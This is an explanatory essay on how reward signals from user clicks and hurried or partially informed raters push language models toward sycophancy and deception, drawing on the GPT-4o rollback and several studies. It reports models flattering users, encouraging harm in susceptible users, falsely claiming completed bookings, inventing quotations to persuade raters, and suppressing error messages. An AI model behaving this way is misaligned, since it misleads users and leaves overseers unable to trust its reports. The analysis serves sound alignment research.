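OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT began praising almost any idea a user had, including impractical and harmful ones. OpenAI writes that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

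Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI reported and what it suspected

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it trains models with several rewards, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

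OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

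Neither account gives the weights of the rewards or explains how OpenAI turned clicks into a score. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without each change, which would show how much the thumbs reward mattered. In the April statement, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping its models, so clicks may have influenced earlier versions too.

### What a click leaves out

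A thumbs-up is a single bit of feedback, so it doesn't show whether the response solved the user's problem or the user merely enjoyed being complimented.

The click also rates a single answer rather than comparing two, because the user usually sees only one. Engineers therefore can't use the Bradley-Terry loss directly and may instead train a reward model to predict the chance of a click. That chance depends on the user and the subject as well as on the answer. Someone asking about a rejected visa application may dislike every accurate reply, while someone chatting about a holiday may like almost anything. The effects of user and subject cancel in a preference pair, since both answers respond to the same prompt.

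Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people receive a frank answer and 700 are satisfied, while another 1,000 receive a flattering answer and 600 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up after the frank answer and 2% do after the flattering one, the frank answer gets 7 thumbs-up and the flattering answer gets 12, even though the flattering answer satisfied fewer people.

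Users also tend to rate advice before they have tried it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up months before learning whether quitting was a mistake.

### How an added reward reverses a ranking

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.5 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1, the flattering answer's total lead is

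−0.3 + 0.5w

The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.6. The last column of the table shows how often the optimal policy would flatter with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that flatters half the time.

| Weight on thumbs reward | Lead of the flattering answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 5% |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 73% |
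| 1 | 0.20 | 88% |

At a thumbs weight of 0.3, flattery becomes almost four times as common, although the frank answer still scores higher. If the two weights must add up to 1, raising the thumbs weight lowers the primary reward's weight, and the ranking reverses at a thumbs weight of just 0.375.

Several changes that look harmless separately can together have the same effect. Suppose three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.12. With any one of them, the frank answer still leads by 0.18 and the policy flatters 14% of the time. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06 and the policy flatters 65% of the time. OpenAI says it often tests small training adjustments separately before combining them, so this could have happened in April. But it also evaluates the combined model, and it missed the problem there too.

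### Meta's test of a click reward

Meta added a reward of this kind to a chatbot's training and measured the results with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can leave on a message from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had a Love reaction, and treated the absence of a reaction as a negative label.

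They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the weight on the Love reward while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
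| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models said goodbye more often because users tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. With the Love reward at its highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

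The experiment shows how rewarding clicks can make a model less helpful while teaching it habits that attract clicks, but Han's team didn't measure sycophancy. The helpfulness scores also came from another reward model, not from users. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain in Love reactions ran from about 1% to 19%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

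Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted mixture with a constraint, so that the Love reward counts only when an answer has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn no Love reward, no matter how many hearts users gave it. This works only if the helpfulness model gives such answers low scores. If it also scores flattery too highly, the constraint won't help.

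### Why the tests passed the update

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy.

The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model and the rest kept the old one. The company looked at thumbs feedback, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Because training had rewarded answers likely to get a thumbs-up, a favourable thumbs-up count was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

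Meta's results show how closely a reward based on clicks can match an A/B test based on clicks. Across ten earlier versions of its chatbot, the Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the Love reactions that users gave each version. The reward model is therefore good at forecasting clicks, but the live click count adds little independent evidence of quality. Usage may not add much either, because people in Meta's data who left more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active the following week, though this correlation doesn't show that pleasing answers brought them back.

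Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

### Training on simulated users

Researchers had warned about thumbs feedback months before the April update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the policy with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

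In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip. The model also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views.

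The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while behaving appropriately with the others.

This can happen despite the majority's feedback because a policy can choose a different answer for each prompt. Suppose harmful encouragement scores 1 point higher than good advice with the 2% and 1 point lower with everyone else. If a model couldn't distinguish the users, the average gap would be −0.96 and it would almost never encourage harm. If the prompt reveals that the user is susceptible, the gap is +1, and at a KL coefficient of 0.1 the optimal policy would almost always give the harmful encouragement. In the main experiment, the prompts described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that targeting also occurred without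 that description.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding preference data about safety did little to reduce it in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after the harmful training, and did not change for the model that targeted 2% of users. A standard sycophancy test before the GPT-4o release might therefore have caught general flattery but missed flattery aimed at a few people.

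Williams and colleagues' results show that susceptible users can be rare and still change how a model treats them. The experiments don't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. They also acknowledge that their setup for advice about risky actions was unrealistic. Training on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

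### Changes at OpenAI

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models before release.

To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paid users.

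OpenAI doesn't say whether the same kind of grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If so, the scores may overstate the improvement. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, argues that making sycophancy less obvious is a real short-term improvement, but that training against sycophancy could eventually make it harder to notice.

In May 2025 OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its release checks. In October it introduced an evaluation for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

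### Later measurements

Independent studies still found sycophancy in models from several companies. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, in a study published in *Science* in 2026. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

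Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more or less sycophancy over time. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when a user objected was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so this result doesn't show that preference labels alone are responsible.

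These studies measure different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers define sycophancy in different ways and rarely ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic. Results can also depend on how researchers access a model, so tests through one interface may not describe what users of another see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared answers from chat interfaces with those from the programming interfaces that developers use.

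The evidence on what users want is also mixed. Participants in the *Science* study preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model, which already favoured the user's initial view, with one they had told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the second less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some agreement but not too much, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best.

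## Raters who cannot see the error

A rater with three minutes to check an answer against a long article will miss some errors. Some kinds of error are harder to spot than others, so raters' mistakes don't act like randomly flipped labels. Reinforcement learning can make the harder-to-spot errors more common.

### How haste becomes a direction for training

Suppose hurried raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, picking the correct answer if they spot the error and picking at random if they miss it. If they spot every kind of error 40% of the time, the correct answer wins 70% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. All wrong answers get the same score, so training makes correct answers more common but doesn't change which errors the policy makes when it is wrong.

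Now suppose raters spot crude errors 80% of the time and subtle ones 10% of the time. A correct answer beats a crudely wrong one 90% of the time and a subtly wrong one 55% of the time, for gaps of 2.20 and 0.20. The subtly wrong answer therefore scores 2 points above the crudely wrong one, although both are wrong. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy depends on whether the reference model can solve the problem:

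| Problem | Correct | Crude error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solved, before training | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Sometimes solved, after training | 88% | about 0% | 12% |
| Never solved, before training | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Never solved, after training | 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

On the first problem, training mostly does what the developers want. On the second, the policy is wrong as often after training as before, but raters spot 10% of its errors, down from 62.5%. Testing the reward model's accuracy on pairs of correct and wrong answers wouldn't reveal this, because the model scores the correct answer higher every time.

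### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with real people. In the reading task, taken from the QuALITY dataset, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, taken from the APPS benchmark, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

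The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models, a task-specific one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. Of the three rewards, the researchers designed only this one to imitate hurried checking, since the people whose judgments were used to fit the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

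Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether they came from the policy before or after training. Correctness barely changed, but the raters' judgments did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
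|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, which the researchers calculated on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time. Neither readers nor programmers seemed to be trying less hard. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

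The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the policy sometimes argued for one option and then the other when defending a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and readers found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and logic that was harder to follow, so programmers relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

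As a control, the researchers trained policies on true correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO alone, caused the effect.

### A replication with the passage restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in the code for the reading task. Neither reward model received the passage during the policy's training. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but could not check the facts. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, cut at 482 tokens. In 88.6% of the training examples, GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the answer.

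Most of the reading questions therefore resembled the problem in the second half of the first table, where the policy cannot reliably be right and can only become more convincing. Consistent with this explanation, the policy was right about 52% of the time before training, close to chance for two options, and in the replication it learned to give the same letter in about 98% of its answers. Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these limits. The paper doesn't mention that the passages were shortened, but an appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them.

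The replication used the original code and reproduced the main training result for the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The team then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to fit the longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions to explain how to tell verified quotations from unverified ones. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

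In a further run, the team kept the new model and instructions but removed the passage from the reward model's input and shortened the policy's copy again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so Chandna and colleagues concluded that reward hacking had disappeared. This conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive could still mislead people, and the team didn't repeat the study with human raters. Their summary also attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but in this run it disappeared while the text was still missing.

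Wen's team replied that they had chosen the flaws in the reward models deliberately. They argued that real judges often have no time to read a long source and that developers with less computing power commonly shorten inputs. They added that they had never trained the policy on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In an objection on the critique's LessWrong page, one commenter said that they personally had not understood the study as an experiment with deliberately flawed training, and that several later papers had not treated it as one either. The objection is fair, because the original paper describes its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline".

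The human results still show that the trained policies misled raters more often. The reading task, however, provides little evidence about RLHF when the policy and the reward model can both read the source. The programming result is better supported. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could encourage dense programs. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the task. The programming task's main statistical weakness is that it had only ten raters, and the rise in their error rate has a p-value of 0.049.

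### When the rater reads only the log

Even with plenty of time, raters can misjudge an answer if they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns in this case. In its theory, the rater forms a belief about the part they can't see and chooses between results by their expected value under that belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness. This rater is neither hasty nor biased toward any kind of answer.

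In one example, a software agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation is worth 5 points, a failed one is worth −1, and skipping the task is worth 0. The installation succeeds half the time. The rater reads only the log, which by default records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can switch on a longer log that also records success, but the rater dislikes reading it, which lowers the value of a success by 1 point.

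The true value of a quiet installation is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, and with the long log it is 1.5. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, a rater who believes with probability t that the agent installed it assigns a value of 5t. This rater therefore values a quiet installation at 0.5 × 5t − 0.5. The table compares a trusting rater with a suspicious one.

| Action | True value | Judged value, t = 90% | Judged value, t = 10% |
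|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the long log | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

With the trusting rater, the policy learns to skip the installation and gets 4.5 points of credit for work it never did, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, the policy learns to install NumPy with the long log, giving up half a point of true value to show that it did the work. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan what comes next.

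The policy switches from one behaviour to the other at t = 30%. It never chooses quiet installation, the best action, at any fixed level of trust, because quiet installation sometimes produces a visible error, while skipping always produces the silent log that the rater trusts.

The two failures follow from a short argument. Let over be the average amount by which a rater overestimates a policy's results, and under the average amount by which they underestimate them. For any policy,

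judged value − true value = over − under

If neither the policy with the highest judged value nor the policy with the highest true value is best by both measures, the first has a higher judged value and a lower true value than the second. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the first policy, so its overestimation must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both. Higher overestimation with a higher judged value is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower true value is overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove this for the case in which each outcome always produces the same observation, and note that the problem also applies to DPO.

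A second example shows how an agent can learn to hide errors. The agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards, with an option that suppresses error messages. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 point in total, a visible CUDA failure −4, and a hidden one −5. A rater who sees no message about CUDA and thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or hidden a failure assigns −2, the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure therefore scores higher than a visible one. If attempting the installation is worthwhile, RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors unless the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6. In Williams's simulations, described earlier, a chatbot similarly learned to claim bookings it had never made.

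As with a bias that raters share, more labels don't solve the problem. Lang and colleagues suggest including the rater's beliefs in the reward model's training. If the developers know t, they can recover the true values from the ratings in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example. There, a successful installation looks the same with and without error suppression, so the ratings determine only an average of the two values. The reward model could then give a success with error suppression a very high value without contradicting any rating.

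The researchers simulated four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose one in only one version, although the researchers attribute one of its three successes to luck. Because the simulations used tiny tasks and artificial raters whose exact choice probabilities went into training, they check the mathematics but don't show how often real training fails this way. Using this remedy with real raters would also require estimating their beliefs, which differ from person to person.

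### Image classifiers and wrong labels

Experiments with image classifiers seem to suggest that flawed ratings should do little harm. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random, yet the best network reached 91% accuracy. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network sorting small photographs into ten categories reached 85%.

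*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical version of this result. Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows if errors are equally likely to produce any wrong label and the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. With ten categories, the limit is 90%. A preference pair has two possible winners, so the corresponding limit is 50%, as in the formula for random flips.

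This robustness requires a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick's networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. That is close to the growth expected from the rule for random flips, under which the number of labels grows with the square of the dilution, here (51/11)², or about 21-fold.

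Raters make systematic mistakes. If they consistently overlook the same kind of error, a reward model that predicts their choices well will also learn to reward that error. Flawed ratings can therefore do more than the slight harm some people expect. Those people argue from results like these that if a network can learn the digits from labels barely better than chance, a language model should also be able to learn what people want from imperfect ratings.

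Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that made some wrong labels more common than others, such as the labels of digits that networks most often confuse. The networks still did well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other. But every image of a given digit had the same chance of being mislabelled, whereas a rater is more likely to approve a wrong answer when it is convincing.

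In Wen's reading task, readers approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% to 70% afterward, so most of their verdicts on wrong answers went from correct to incorrect. Programmers approved 48% of the wrong programs after training. That average may include some programs that almost everyone would approve and others that almost no one would.

Even if most labels are right, a policy can learn to make errors that raters miss. In the example of the hurried rater, the correct answer beat the subtly wrong one 55% of the time, so a classifier with enough labels would learn to rank the two correctly. But on the problem it couldn't solve, the policy still moved from crude errors to subtle ones. A classifier is usually tested on images that someone else chose, whereas a policy generates its own answers and can move toward the kind that raters judge least accurately.

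The classifier results and Shen's experiments with flipped preference labels are therefore good evidence that random mistakes are tolerable, but they don't address mistakes that depend on the answer. An experiment by Stiennon's team also gives some support to the milder view. When the KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model, people preferred its summaries to the reference model's, and quality fell only when the policy moved further away. But people could see that the overoptimized summaries were bad, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when raters miss the error.

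Chandna's replication gives stronger support to the milder view. The general reward model learned from ordinary preference votes, with whatever biases they contain, yet training with it raised accuracy by 23 points once both models could read the passage. However, the replication covered only one setting, where the policy could find the answers in the text.

In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was rewarded when human raters thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. People who think raters' regular mistakes do less harm point out that this policy learned from scratch, whereas a language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and the KL penalty then limits how far RLHF moves it from that starting point. But that writing also contains much information about how people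 make mistakes. Wen's programming policy had such pretraining too, and its wrong programs still fooled raters more often after RLHF than before. Repeating that task with complete problem statements and more raters would be a better test of how much harm regular mistakes do.

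## Noisy rewards in pay schemes and in training

Employers who pay for performance also rely on imperfect measurements. A salesperson's monthly total depends partly on luck, and test results miss much of what a good teacher does. A standard result in economics is that an employer should offer a smaller bonus when the measurement is noisier. This advice doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because it assumes that employees dislike risk. Economists' findings about unmeasured work carry over better.

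### Why noise lowers the best bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a linear contract, which pays a fixed wage plus b for each unit of the measured result. In the simplest case, an employee chooses an effort e, and the employer sees only the measured result, which is e plus random noise with mean zero and variance v. Effort costs the employee ce²/2. The employee also dislikes uncertain pay and would accept r/2 less on average for each unit by which the variance of pay falls.

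Effort earns the employee be and costs ce²/2, so the best choice is e = b/c. Luck doesn't affect this choice, because the variance of pay is b²v however hard the employee works. But the employer has to offer a wage that covers both the effort and the risk, or the employee will work elsewhere. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, the surplus left for the two of them to share is

e − ce²/2 − rb²v/2

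Substituting e = b/c and setting the slope with respect to b to zero gives the best bonus rate:

b = 1/(1 + rcv)

With r = c = 1, noise has these effects:

| Noise variance v | Best bonus rate | Effort | Surplus | Surplus if the rate stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

Noise reduces effort in this model only because the employer responds by cutting the bonus rate. If the rate stayed at 1, the employee would work just as hard at v = 4 as at v = 0, but would need 2 extra units of pay to accept the risk. An employee who didn't mind risk (r = 0) should get a rate of 1 however noisy the measurement is.

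Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a straight-line bonus is the best contract when the employee can adjust effort continuously while watching the results come in.

### Fresh noise in training

In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, each sampled answer changes the policy by its advantage times ∇ log π(y | x). Suppose the scorer adds a fresh error to every score, with mean zero and no connection to the answer. The error adds a term to each update, but this term averages to zero, so the expected update doesn't change. (GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation breaks this rule, because noise enlarges the divisor.)

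Noise raises the number of samples that training needs. Suppose poem A is truly 0.1 points better than poem B, and the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1. With n samples of each poem, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of √(2/n). A difference of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero when n is 800, or 3,200 if the standard deviation is 2.

Training never calculates those averages, but the sum of its updates has much the same effect. Suppose the policy writes A with probability σ(θ), starting from θ = 0. With a step size of 0.01, 1,600 sampled poems move θ toward A by about 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. This only works if the step size is small. With a step size of 10, a single score that is one point too high moves θ by about 5, and the policy then writes that poem 99% of the time. It rarely writes the other poem again, so it has few chances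 to correct the mistake.

Ordinary policy-gradient training maximizes the average reward regardless of its variance, so r is zero in the economists' formula. The closest counterpart to the cost of effort is the KL penalty. For a small shift θ away from a 50/50 reference model, the penalty is about βθ²/8, which grows with the square of the shift just as ce²/2 grows with the square of effort. The best shift is the reward gap divided by β, just as the best effort is b/c. But engineers impose the KL penalty on purpose, and nobody has to compensate the policy for it.

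The two cases also differ when rewards are very small. If an employee's first unit of effort costs 0.3, a bonus rate of 0.2 produces no effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that getting even a little effort then requires a substantial bonus, and the employer must also pay the employee for the risk that bonus brings. A policy has no such threshold, so even a reward gap of 0.01 moves it slightly.

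Engineers may still have good reason to weaken a reward whose errors repeat, as a fitted reward model's do. Weakening it resembles the employer's smaller bonus, but the purpose is to limit the damage from a misleading measurement, not to reduce anyone's risk.

Economists make a similar distinction between passing and lasting luck. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain that a worker whose luck changes independently from one short period to the next can use savings to even out good and bad periods. The paper instead models luck that lasts a whole career and that saving cannot average out, such as a talent that employers discover only slowly.

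### Rewarding one task and hoping for another

Rewards can fail even without noise. In his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr described organizations that reward one behaviour while wanting another. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but mostly reward research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why a careful employer might respond by paying no bonus. They consider a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which tests measure, or on creative thinking, which they don't. Suppose the teacher cares about pay and total hours worked, but not about how those hours are divided. The teacher will then spend every hour on whichever task pays more, and will do both only if an extra hour earns the same from each. Teaching creative thinking can't earn a bonus because tests don't measure it, so an employer who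 wants both tasks done can't pay a bonus for teaching basic skills either.

A fixed wage works in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point, the employee doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow instructions. Suppose a building contractor is happy to work ten hours on a home, and the value of the job equals the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. At a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each, for a value of 25. Any bonus for finishing on time would move all ten hours to speed and reduce the value to zero, even if the contractor didn't mind risk. The result is so extreme because the model assumes that work done without care is worthless.

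The best bonus is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly for the employee's effort. Let k measure how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, with c = 1 and each task worth 1 per unit of effort. If the employer can measure only the first task, and the employee would do some of the second anyway, the best rate for the first is

b = (1 − k)/[1 + rv(1 − k²)]

With r = v = 1, the rate is 0.50 when the tasks are unrelated (k = 0), 0.29 at k = 0.5, and zero at k = 1. If the tasks help each other, so that k = −0.5, the rate is 0.86. At k = 0.5, the rate is only 0.50 even when the first task is measured perfectly.

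Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which could sell through their own staff or through independent agents on commission. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own staff. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit bonus. The firms chose these arrangements, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of measurement.

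### Does a language model have limited effort?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to language models. They treat quality as having many dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. The model divides a fixed budget of effort among them, as if it gave each measured dimension a weight of

λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (true importance)

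and each unmeasured one only the second term. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they should, and usually get less. They explain sycophancy as the result of an evaluation that gives too much weight to user satisfaction and too little to accuracy.

They also claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its evaluation weight exceeds its true importance, but this doesn't follow. Suppose three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation gives them weights of 1.1, 5 and 0, λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. Each dimension should get a third of the effort, but the model gives them 11%, 87% and 2%. The first gets too little effort even though its weight is slightly inflated, because the second's weight is inflated much more. The paper has no experiments, so its value depends on how well its assumptions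 describe real models.

The fixed budget is the most doubtful assumption. A limit on answer length creates such a budget, since words spent on praise leave fewer for explanation. But an answer can become more confident without becoming less accurate. Under the formula for the optimal policy, rewarding one trait does not affect another if the two are independent in the reference model.

The second trait becomes less common if the reference model's answers tend to have one trait or the other but not both. Suppose half of its answers sound confident, and 60% of the confident answers are accurate, compared with 80% of the hedged ones. Overall accuracy is 70%. If confidence earns 0.20 points and accuracy earns nothing, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 sounds confident 88% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 62%. Accuracy would have stayed at 70% if confident and hedged answers had been equally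 accurate. Engineers can check for such correlations by sampling from the reference model before training, which an employer can't do with a new employee.

### Paying by rank

Lazear and Rosen study contests in which two workers compete for two fixed prizes. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins the larger prize, regardless of the margin. They compare winning such a contest with being promoted to company president. The new president's salary may triple in a day, even though their skills haven't changed, because the prospect of that salary motivates everyone competing for the job.

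In such a contest, extra effort pays off only by raising the chance of winning. If the two workers' luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each works until

cost of a little more effort = prize gap × 0.28/σ

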